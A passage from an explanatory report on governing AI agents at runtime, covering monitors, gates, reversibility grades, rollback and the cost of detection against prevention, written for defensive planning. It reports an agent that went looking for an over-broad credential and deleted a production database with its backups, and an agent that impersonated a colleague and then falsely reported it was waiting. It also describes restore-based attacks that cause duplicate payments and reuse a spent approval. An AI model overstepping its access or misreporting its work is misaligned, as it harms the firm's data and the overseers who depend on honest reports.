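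They prove that this method works for renewal properties if a program can decide whether a finite run complies and if doing nothing complies. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Under the payment rule, a beginning complies when no payment is waiting for a confirmation, and the automaton can empty its queue at each such moment.

A monitor can therefore detect a breach of the 60-second rule that no gate can prevent, while an edit automaton can prevent a breach of the payment rule that no running monitor can detect. Ray attributes the gate's failure to the irreversibility of the payment, but the gate also fails because it can only allow an action, block it or substitute another. It cannot delay a payment, though an irreversible payment can wait in a queue like any other.

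Holding the payment fails if the confirmation exists only after payment. Suppose the bank confirms a payment by issuing a receipt once it has moved the money. The automaton waits for the receipt before it releases the payment, but the bank can't issue a receipt for a payment it hasn't received. The automaton prevents unconfirmed payments only by blocking every payment. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example with email. A monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the message should have gone out. They add that some actions behave differently if they run later, so a monitor can't safely hold those either.

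Holding payments also gets harder when each one needs its own confirmation. The agent might pay A, pay B, confirm A, pay C, confirm B, pay D, confirm C, and so on forever. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment at least one is always unconfirmed, so an automaton that must keep all actions in order can't empty its queue. Ligatti and colleagues similarly show that an edit automaton can enforce "everything opened is eventually closed" only if there is a single resource. If the firm doesn't mind the order in which payments reach the bank, the automaton could release each one together with its confirmation. Ligatti and colleagues' looser definition of enforcement allows this because it requires only an equivalent run.

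In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011) examine the overlap between requirements whose violations can be detected (monitorable) and those whose violations can be prevented (enforceable). Their enforcer may store actions and release them later, and when a run violates the requirement, it must output the run's longest correct beginning. They prove that the enforceable requirements are then exactly the "response" properties, whose compliant infinite runs return to a correct state infinitely often. These include all safety properties, requirements that something happen at least once, and "and" and "or" combinations of the two, all of which are also monitorable. The response property "every request is eventually acknowledged" is enforceable but not monitorable. Their example of a requirement that is monitorable but not enforceable is that a server,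 after granting a first request, must at some point start granting every request permanently. It is monitorable because a violation that settles the verdict always remains possible. But a server that alternates forever between granting and denying violates the requirement while still returning to a correct state infinitely often, so its run has no longest correct beginning for the enforcer to output.

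The firm may add a deadline, such as requiring the bank's receipt within an hour. A monitor can now report a missing receipt, but a gate can't prevent the violation, because it happens when the hour runs out and there is no action to block. The gate can refuse a second payment until the first has its receipt, which limits the firm to one unconfirmed payment at a time. For refunds that require a confirmation, ContrAgent instead keeps the requirement pending and reminds the agent at the end of the session. If the confirmation still doesn't come, it records a failure, but by then the customer already has the refund.

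### Order, counts and revocation

A gate can also enforce some requirements that seem to need foresight or unlimited memory. "Log in before opening a customer file" and "send nothing after the user has revoked access" each require the gate to remember a single fact. A daily cap per recipient needs more than a fixed set of counters, because the firm may deal with any number of recipients. Ray's gate starts a new counter for each new recipient. Its memory grows with the number of recipients, but with a suitable index the time for one check grows only with the logarithm of that number.

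The same rules are also fairly easy to check for mistakes. A typing error can produce a rule that never blocks anything, which the firm would want to find before relying on it. Ray proves that a program can find such errors in order rules, caps and revocation. The counters in these rules only go up, so the program can treat all totals above the cap alike. Recipients don't affect one another's totals, so the program can track just one recipient. But no program can find these errors in every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can also go down and be tested for zero, because two such counters can simulate any computer. A gate could still enforce these rules, but the firm would have no general method for finding the ones that never block anything.

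A firm can prevent missed deadlines if it counts them in the agent's steps instead of seconds. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks agent workflows before deployment and can also monitor them as they run. One of its policies requires an agent that has fetched personal data to anonymise it within three steps. A gate can allow two other steps and then refuse everything except the anonymisation. A refused action has no effect and doesn't count as a step, so the agent can't miss the deadline by attempting other actions. It can still stop working without anonymising the data, which this rule doesn't forbid. ContrAgent can require that the anonymisation come next, and it records a failure if the session ends without it.

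Some evidence suggests that gates handle rules of these kinds well. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which gives customer-service agents written procedures with between one and seventeen conditions. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly refrained from acting in 32% of the tasks that the procedure forbade. With ContrAgent it did so in 98%, while the share of permitted tasks it completed fell only from 91% to 90%. SOPBench supplies its procedures as explicit trees of conditions with numerical limits, so the researchers had to do little of the translation that an ordinary policy document requires. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of, so an independent test would be useful.

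It is harder to say how many of a firm's requirements belong to this manageable group. ContrAgent's rules can express conditions on order, history and counts. For another customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out rules that need facts from the company's database. Because they selected rules their method can check, the 37 rules don't show what share of all requirements it could check.

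Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their safety policies can be written in a small language of seven forms. They say the language covers the safety fragment of linear temporal logic, a standard notation for rules about sequences of events. The policies come from six domains, and several refer to published standards such as the EU's data protection regulation. But the researchers wrote the policies themselves, made sure each form occurred at least once, and acknowledge that the set isn't an exhaustive survey of requirements. The result therefore shows that the language can express a range of plausible rules, not that nearly all real requirements are safety properties.

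Five of the policies have the form "if A happens, B must follow". If B only has to follow eventually, no finite run can break the policy, as with the payment-and-confirmation requirement. In Agentproof's language, "eventually" instead means before A happens again, which makes the rule a safety property but never blocks the first A. The "Deploy approval" policy requires an approval to follow each deployment in this sense, so an agent could put unapproved software into service once, and only a second deployment would violate the rule. The name suggests a different rule, that no deployment may happen before its approval. That is an ordinary order rule, which a gate can enforce from the first deployment on.

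### Ten requirements, sorted

| Requirement | When a monitor can report a violation | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment without prior approval | At the unapproved deployment | A gate refuses the deployment |
| At most 1,000 euros a day to one recipient | At the transfer that exceeds the cap | A gate keeps a total for each recipient and day |
| Nothing goes out after the user revokes access | At the first message after the revocation | A gate refuses every later message |
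| Personal data anonymised within three steps of fetching it | At the third step, if it is anything else | A gate refuses any other third step |
| Access ends within 60 seconds of the manager's order | When the minute is over | A gate can't; it can refuse the agent's use of the access after the order |
| The agent reads no medical data | When the record comes back | Label records in advance; otherwise withhold the result, which protects only the agent's context |
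| Orders only for the firm's own use | When later steps reveal another purpose, if they do | Hold the order until someone confirms its purpose |
| No personal data to outsiders | When a classifier or reviewer recognises it | A gate with a classifier, which makes errors; or a stricter rule that a program can decide |
| Scripts upload no customer files | When the connection log arrives | A firewall refuses connections to unknown addresses |
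| Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation | Never during the run; at the end of the session, if it has one | Hold the payment until the confirmation, unless the confirmation exists only after payment |

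## Sort the actions by whether they can be undone, and test the undo

For several requirements in the table above, the firm learns of a violation only after the action has taken effect. How much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. So the firm has to sort the agent's actions by whether they can be undone, as well as sorting its requirements, and check that the undo works.

### Five levels of reversibility

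Waghmare and Sufi grade actions on a five-level scale they call Reversibility Classes. The examples below apply their criteria to an office agent.

| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading an invoice | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | Editing a private ledger that keeps old versions | Act, then notify |
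| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Transferring money that only the recipient can send back | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate the effect | Emailing a salary list to an outsider | Never act without a person's decision |

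R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the power to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Each condition needs its own check. For example, an audit log may contain the old value of every field even though nobody has the power to restore those values.

Disclosure always fails the third condition, so a call that is meant to deliver content to outsiders is graded R4 even if the firm keeps backups. Incidental notifications are harder to grade. If the agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar, the calendar may also email everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi grade such a call by whether the calendar entry can be restored. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts the email would choose a higher class, and that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

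The same tool can belong to different classes depending on what the agent asks it to do. A database tool can count rows or delete them, so the scheme allows rules that assign a lower class when a request matches a narrowly defined harmless form. Beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, isn't enough for a query to qualify, because the query can still call functions that change something. A call's worst effect determines its class, and an unrecognised call counts as R4.

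A firm can also make some actions restorable by saving the earlier state first. The software must confirm that the copy exists before it lets the call run. If the copy fails, the action keeps its original grade. This works for a private file, but a copy of the firm's payment records cannot bring back a payment.

The grades measure only how well the firm can recover. A compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. The grades also don't cover malfunctions, in which the tool does something other than what the agent asked.

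### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half are classed as irreversible, and only 49 as restorable or compensable. The registry is a draft that they prepared with AI assistance, so these figures reflect their judgments, not how often real agents take irreversible actions.

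The protocol already lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads, can destroy data or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could verify them. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter. It was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33. Part of the disagreement was unavoidable, since no combination of hints translates into "compensable". But if a firm required approval for R2 and above and relied on the hints, 20 tools that would need approval under the registry's classes would run without it.

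It isn't clear that the registry is right in those cases. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, withheld judgment on two and rated the other 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six lower. This was a weak check, because Sufi co-wrote the scheme and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

Sufi's ratings differed most from the registry's in R1, where disagreement matters most because that class lets an agent change things without asking first. His ratings matched the registry for only one of the 31 tools in R1, compared with 28 of the 34 in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4. He rated 15 of the R1 tools as compensable, ten as hard to recover and five as irreversible. A firm should therefore treat the label "restorable" as a claim to test.

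### Searching for an undo before the call

Instead of looking up a grade, a gate can look for a way back. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that tries to assemble a recovery sequence before it approves a call. Someone first writes down how each tool's effect can be reversed: exactly, exactly under some condition, with a loss such as a cancellation fee, or not at all. Each possible undo step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1, and irreversible effects get 0. POLAR then goes through the proposed calls from last to first, looks for an undo step for each in the current state of the database, and gives the whole sequence $\pi$ the score of its weakest step:

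$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

Suppose the agent is about to book a hotel room and text the booking to a client. Cancelling the room might score 0.86, but the text message scores 0, so the pair scores 0. POLAR refuses anything that scores below 0.80 or for which it can't complete a sequence.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the airline, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. For the shop, five of the six did worse, probably because POLAR kept refusing to process returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to request. Irreversibility is a reason to check an action beforehand, but not enough reason to refuse it.

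Even the airline gains may not come from the search. When Kang and colleagues removed every undo step available to POLAR for the airline, it refused nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. POLAR also never runs the sequence it finds, which Kang and colleagues call a hypothesis about recovery rather than proof that recovery would succeed.

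### Rollback, step by step

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint, combined with a compensating action for every effect that has already happened since. This takes four steps:

1. Before the task, save a snapshot of the agent's context and of the files it may change.
2. Log every outside effect, together with the details needed to reverse it, such as a booking reference.
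3. If the task fails, restore the snapshot.
4. Go through the log from the last entry to the first and compensate each effect.

The log has to be stored outside the snapshot. Otherwise the third step would erase the list that the fourth one needs.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, present software that adds logging and compensation to existing agents, and illustrate it with a trip that needs a flight, a hotel and a car. Suppose the flight costs 420 euros and the hotel 300, and that the hotel refuses to cancel:

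| Step | Result | Effects still in place | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | Booked | Flight | 420 |
| Book the hotel | Booked | Flight, hotel | 720 |
| Book the car | No cars left | Flight, hotel | 720 |
| Cancel the hotel | Hotel refuses | Flight, hotel | 720 |
| Cancel the flight | Full refund | Hotel | 300 |

It's unclear whether the last step should happen at all. In the procedure that Perera and colleagues publish, a failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report, so the traveller would keep the flight as well as the room. Continuing the rollback would save 420 euros, but a traveller who has to pay for the room anyway might prefer to fly and take a taxi. Software can't tell from the log which the traveller would prefer, so the error report has to reach someone who can decide while the flight is still refundable.

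The reverse order protects steps that depend on earlier ones. If the hotel had given a discount to passengers of that airline, cancelling the flight first might have made the room more expensive. The idea comes from databases. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, each with its own compensating transaction, and called the series a saga. If the steps $T_1$ to $T_j$ succeed and the next one fails, the system runs

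$$T_1\, T_2 \cdots T_j\, C_j \cdots C_2\, C_1$$

where $C_i$ compensates $T_i$. The failed step needs no compensation because each short transaction either completes or leaves nothing behind. An agent's tools often lack this guarantee. If the request for the car had timed out, the rental company might still have made the booking. RAC writes a "pending" entry before each call, which at least shows that there is something to clear up.

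RAC also needs a record of which action reverses which. It takes this from the developer's settings or the tool's description, or failing that, from a language model. If none of these supplies an answer, RAC treats the tool as having no side effects. With this default, RAC would skip an email that tells a client about the trip, which has no reverse, and could still report a complete rollback. Perera and colleagues defend the default with the example of a print command, which also has no reverse but shouldn't stop an ordinary program. Waghmare and Sufi's default would instead put the unknown tool in R4 before it ran.

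In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash with RAC, it succeeded in two of three runs. Without RAC, it failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. Using GPT-5.4, a stronger model, with RAC, it also failed all three. Six runs with RAC are too few to compare the models, but four failures are a poor result for a recovery mechanism.

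### How rarely recovery is complete

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and finds that only 27 offer any kind of rollback. Those 27 include works that restore the agent's own memory, compensate for a half-finished task, or undo an effect in the outside world. The paper reports that the last kind is the rarest.

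Products offer more ways to recover, but users' reports of them are discouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects public evidence on 50 agent systems, including 128 reports of someone using a recovery mechanism in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and ten reports were unclear. Rollback led to full recovery in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint in one of 27. Logs did best, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no failures, because they let people find out what had happened and repair it themselves. None of the 38 products and open-source systems offered a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems.

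These figures aren't failure rates, because most of the reports come only from GitHub issues, which people open when something has gone wrong, not when an undo works. Language models also first labelled the reports, although Hapuarachchi checked every label. The reports are more useful for showing how recovery fails. In one, a user of the coding assistant Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes to the project.

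### A restore can erase a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this kind of loss in a controlled experiment. An agent edited a text file, a second writer changed it, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways. They repeated each case with four versions of the file, and all four gave the same result.

| Method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
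|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Restored | Later edit lost | Later edit lost |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Restored | Left for a person | Left for a person |
| Three-way merge | Restored | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept | Left for a person |

A three-way merge compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from anyone else's. It can't do this when both writers have changed the same line, so a person has to decide how to resolve the conflict.

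Undoing a commit in Git, a version-control system, did not fully restore the earlier state in two tests, although the registry had listed the tool as restorable. In the first test, the agent committed its work, a colleague added another commit, and the researchers then ran the documented undo command. This command goes back by one commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. In the second test, the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. Undoing it brought back the files, but Git no longer had any record that a merge was in progress.

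In a SQLite database, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action, but it also destroyed the row. The database was back in exactly its original state, so a test that only compared it before and after would have reported a perfect recovery. Saving the old value and writing it back only if the agent's value was still there worked better, because it preserved later changes to both the same row and other rows.

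The experiments used small artificial examples, so they show that these losses can happen but not how often. The writers also took turns, so the experiments don't cover what happens when a colleague saves a change while the undo is running.

### A restored agent can pay twice

An agent that goes back to a point before a payment has no memory of having paid, so it may pay again. Payment software normally prevents duplicates by attaching a unique reference to each payment, and the bank ignores a second request with the same reference. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this protection fails when a language model writes the request.

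In their example, a user asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The agent makes up a payment reference and pays. It then asks for a receipt from a service that Bob controls, and the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software automatically restores a checkpoint saved before the payment. The agent writes the request again with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Bob has now received 1,000 dollars, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers.

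Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using the coding tool Claude Code with the language model Qwen3-32B. All ten runs that included a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The small test bank provides little evidence of how often real agents pay twice, but a large sample isn't needed to show that a vulnerability exists when it appears in every run with a restore. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found user reports of repeated or leftover effects for all of them.

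A restore can also revive a used approval. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both trials where the server checked only that the approval was genuine. A server that kept its own list of used approvals refused every attempt. The office firm's list of unused approvals therefore has to stay out of any snapshot the agent can restore.

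Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, also called ACRFence, that keeps a log of irreversible effects outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request is for the same payment with a new reference, the agent gets the old receipt and no money moves. If the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet built it, and they point out that the second model could misjudge a request or be tricked. For invoices, a simpler protection is to have ordinary code derive the reference from the invoice number, so that the agent's second request carries the same reference as the first.

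A faithful restore can also go wrong without repeating an action. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removes malware from a software project, scans the project and records that it is clean. Someone then restores the old files but not the agent's old memory, so the agent still remembers the clean scan and releases the infected version as verified. The snapshot and the scan result are both genuine, but the scan result describes the files as they were before the restore. Wu and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind on Hermes, an agent whose rollback restores the project's files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation.

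### A backup can share the fate of the original

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent was working on a task in the company's staging environment, a separate system for testing. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* recounts that the agent had a problem with a credential, searched local files for another, and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The token allowed far more than the task needed. The agent used it to send a single command, volumeDelete, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation.

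Nine seconds later, the production database and its backups were gone. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the backups were lost because Railway stored them in the same volume as the database. The newest copy elsewhere was three months old, and PocketOS's customers had to reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours later, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data.

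Accounts of how the incident ended differ mainly because they were published at different times. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* described months of data as wiped out. A few days later, Tom's Hardware quoted a new post by Crane, who said Railway's chief executive had just told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware adds that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway's own blog post, as daily.dev summarises it, also reports the recovery.

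For planning purposes, the deletion still shouldn't count as reversible, because PocketOS couldn't restore the data itself and Railway had at first indicated that it couldn't either. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A firm that assessed the command in advance should have graded it R4, or at best R3 if it had reason to count on the provider's help.

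The same thread shows that whether a deletion can be undone depends on how it is made. Customers who deleted a volume by hand in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to recover it, but the command that the agent used had no such period. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to that command and delayed the deletion of backups. Customers can now undo such a deletion, but only if somebody notices it in time.

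Several copies kept with one provider can all be lost at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of a fund with 124 billion dollars. The fund had copies in more than one region, but the deletion affected them too, and only a backup with another company saved the data. Railway depends on Google Cloud, which took Railway offline by blocking its account on 20 May 2026, less than four weeks after the PocketOS deletion. At a minimum, no credential an agent could find should be able to delete both the data and the backup.

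### Three tests before calling an action reversible

A firm can check most of this before it lets an agent act alone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure instead of an informal instruction to restore the previous version. It also advises identifying irreversible side effects before switching the agent on.

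In a restore drill, the agent performs the action on a copy of the system with its real permissions, including any deletion they allow. The person who would be on duty then tries to bring back the earlier state, using only their normal access. The firm should decide beforehand which parts of the restored state must match the original, because the Git test would have passed if Waghmare and Sufi had compared only the files. It should also record how long the restore takes. If the restore needs a call to the provider, the action isn't R1.

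The drill has to use the firm's own set-up. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Text in a plain input field came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a field with formatting was lost in all three.

For compensable actions, the drill should include a compensation that fails. In the travel example, the firm would make the hotel's cancellation return an error and check that the error report reaches someone who can still cancel the flight.

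A **later-writer test** checks whether undoing the agent's change also erases work done after it. The agent makes its change, a colleague changes something else in the same file or table, and then someone runs the undo. The undo should remove the agent's change and keep the colleague's. A second run puts both changes in the same place, where it is usually best for the undo to stop and prompt a person to decide. If the firm can't prevent an undo from overwriting later work, it can call the action restorable only until someone else changes the data.

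In a replay test, the firm connects the agent to a simulated bank or mail server and stops it just after it makes a payment or sends a message, before it records the result. The firm then restores the latest checkpoint, lets the agent continue, and counts the payments or messages the server received. The count can't rely on the agent's own log because the restore may have erased the first payment from it. The firm should also try to reuse a spent approval.

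The replay test needs many runs, because a language model may word its request differently each time. If a duplicate occurred after one restore in four, ten test runs would still show no duplicates about 6% of the time. A firm that sees no duplicates in 100 runs can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%, at least for the kind of crash it simulated.

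## Decide where detection is enough

An undo that passes these tests helps only if someone starts it in time. The monitor needs time to report the violation, a person needs time to read the alarm and decide what to do, and the undo itself takes time. If the undo window has length $W$, counted from the effect, the undo succeeds only when

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} + t_{\text{undo}} \le W.$$

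Detection is enough for an action if this inequality holds and the firm can accept the harm done before the undo is complete. That harm can be too great even when the undo is timely. If a car rental company recovers its booking database after three hours with every record intact, its customers may have waited three hours for their cars.

The firm should test the inequality with slow cases, not averages. If an agent working through the weekend breaks a rule on Friday evening, the alarm may go unread until Monday.

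### Three actions and their undo windows

The table applies the rule to the office agent, with invented times.

| Action | Detect | Respond | Undo | Undo window | Is detection enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the ledger | 24 hours | 36 hours | 10 minutes | 30 days | Yes, unless a payment depends on the edit |
| Transfer at 2 pm | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 hours | Yes |
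| Transfer at 3 pm | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour | No |
| Public post with the wrong opening hours | 12 hours | 1 hour | 1 minute | About a day | Yes |
| Public post with a salary list | 12 hours | 1 hour | 1 minute | Until someone reads it | No |

The firm keeps old versions of the ledger for 30 days, so a nightly check can catch a bad edit while the firm can still undo it. But if the agent pays invoices every afternoon using account numbers from the ledger, a wrong number could send money to a stranger within hours. The check would then have to catch the edit before the next payment.

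The bank accepts recalls until 4 pm. The delays for a transfer add up to 85 minutes, so the clerk can recall anything the agent pays by 2:35 pm but may be too late to recall later payments. The firm could rely on the monitor until 2:35 pm and require approval after that. If the bank's log arrived every five minutes instead of every thirty, the cut-off would move only to 3 pm, because the clerk's response is the longest delay.

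The two posts use the same tool, and the firm can delete either within a minute. Deletion is enough for the wrong opening hours, since the harm is a few customers at a locked door. Deleting the salary list works only before the first outsider reads it, and the firm can't know when that happens. The firm therefore has to check what a post contains before publishing it, even though the check will sometimes make mistakes.

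### What detection and a gate would cost

Whether detection is cheaper than a gate depends mainly on how often attempts to undo harmful calls succeed. In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 calls a month, of which ten are harmful, and each harmful call costs 50,000 dollars unless someone undoes it. A gate misses 10% of the harmful calls and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones, at 5 dollars per false block. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful calls, but only after they have taken effect.

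| Method | Harmful calls left standing, on average | Loss from them | Cost of false blocks | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | $50,000 | $1,000 | about $51,000 |
| Detection, nothing undone | 10 | $500,000 | none | $500,000 |
| Detection, 95% of detected calls undone | 0.6 | $29,750 | none | about $30,000 |

If $u$ is the share of detected calls that someone undoes, detection costs $500{,}000 \times (1 - 0.99u)$ dollars. This equals the gate's 51,000 dollars when $u$ is about 0.91, so detection is cheaper than the gate only if someone undoes more than about 91% of the detected calls.

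The undo rate depends on the timing rule. Suppose the harmful calls are transfers, spread evenly between 9 am and 4 pm. About a fifth go out after 2:35 pm, so the clerk can count on recalling only 80%. Detection then costs about $104,000, twice as much as the gate.

The result also depends on the monitor catching more violations than the gate, which requires information the gate lacked. If the monitor only ran the gate's check a minute later, it would catch 90% of them, and the undo would have to succeed in 99.8% of detected cases to match the gate.

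With these figures, using both methods is far cheaper than using either alone. The gate misses one harmful call a month, which the monitor can still catch. At a 95% undo rate, the total is about 4,000 dollars if the gate and the monitor make unrelated mistakes. If the monitor misses only calls that the gate also misses, the total is about 8,000 dollars.

The comparison leaves out the cost of building and running either system, the delay a gate adds, the price of each undo and the harm done before it. It also assumes that the monitor raises no false alarms. If the monitor flagged 2% of the harmless calls and each alarm took 100 dollars of someone's time, detection would cost about 20,000 dollars more, erasing nearly all of its advantage over the gate. The comparison also uses averages, and a single month can be worse than average. If the outcomes of the ten calls are independent, the firm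 has about a 46% chance each month of at least one unrecovered loss even with a 95% undo rate, and about a 65% chance with the gate alone.

### The case for permitting first

Outside computing, people depend on detection more than on prevention. Lampson (2009) argues that the risk of jail keeps burglars out, not the lock on the front door. They could get through the lock, but even a small chance of jail makes burglary a bad way to earn money. He would therefore let a computer accept risky input from anyone who can be held accountable, and deal with misbehaviour afterwards. The punishment need not be severe, and undoing the action is often enough. He calls this the financial system's main tool for security.

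In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson concludes that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers are more important than preventing them. He compares the cost of protection with the cost of recovering from a loss, multiplied by the chance that the loss occurs. Safe deposit boxes can resist determined thieves, but people use them only for a few valuables because they are expensive and inconvenient. Credit card companies accept some fraud for the same reason.

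Lampson also notes that people with too little access can't do their work and complain at once, but nobody notices that people have too much access until an audit or an attack. This is a problem for gates in particular, because a firm that adjusts its gate in response to complaints will tend to loosen it.

He acknowledges two limits to the argument. Undoing damage doesn't help with secrecy, and avoiding mistakes in the first place matters more in national security, where the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish the attacker. His 2009 proposal gives each user two separate machines. One holds everything important and accepts input only from accountable sources. The other accepts anything, but the user keeps nothing on it that must stay secret or would be a serious loss, and resets it when something goes wrong. He therefore allows the most input where the user can undo the damage.

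*Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) develops a similar idea called optimistic access control. Suppose an employee comes in early to print a proposal due that day and finds that someone has changed the printer's settings. The administrator isn't there, and an ordinary system would not let the employee fix them. An optimistic system allows the fix, records it and lets the administrator reverse it later if it was unreasonable.

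Povey's system still blocks actions that the administrator considers dangerous. It allows a questionable action only if someone has certified a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state. It must also write everything needed for the reversal to a log that users can add to but not change. The system therefore still checks each action before it runs, but for questionable actions it checks whether they can be undone rather than whether they are right. Povey built a prototype that checks programs' requests to the operating system and can reverse their changes to files.

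Povey recommends the approach for work such as health care, where people collaborate under time pressure and a refusal can do harm. He judges that in accounting and finance the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit. The approach also assumes that users generally behave well and seldom need to take questionable actions. An agent could repeat the same mistake many times before an administrator opens the log. A firm that allows actions first and reviews them later would therefore also have to limit the number of unreviewed actions.

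### When the agent acts and the operator pays

Lampson's burglar stays away from the house because he doesn't want to go to jail. An agent can't be fined or jailed, and its run has usually ended before any investigation begins. Its developer can train it to follow rules, but that is prevention, because it changes what the agent does without anyone having to catch it first. Someone could also threaten punishment in the agent's instructions, but relying on this would be unwise without evidence that the agent responds to the threat even when it is unlikely to be caught.

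The penalty falls on the operator or on the company that developed the agent, and either can respond by removing a tool, narrowing a permission or installing a gate. Suppose the harmful calls in the cost example hurt other people, so the operator loses money only when a victim traces the harm to the operator and obtains compensation. Each month, the gate prevents nine harmful calls that would do 450,000 dollars of damage, and its false blocks cost about 1,000 dollars. Leaving aside the cost of building it, the gate pays for itself if the operator expects to compensate at least one victim in 450. For an irreversible action, accountability is therefore mainly a reason for the operator to prevent the harm.

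This incentive is weak when victims can't tell whose agent harmed them, and it is limited by what the operator owns. A firm with $100,000 has little financial reason to care whether it causes a loss of $1 million or $10 million. Deterrence also works only if someone detects enough violations, and the available evidence on detection is not encouraging.

### Ignored warnings in 95 failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and nobody had changed the name back.

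Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to find out how common such missed warnings are. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified.

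An agent or a checking tool clearly flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents attempted a correction in 34 runs, at least five of them without a clear flag, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four attempts removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

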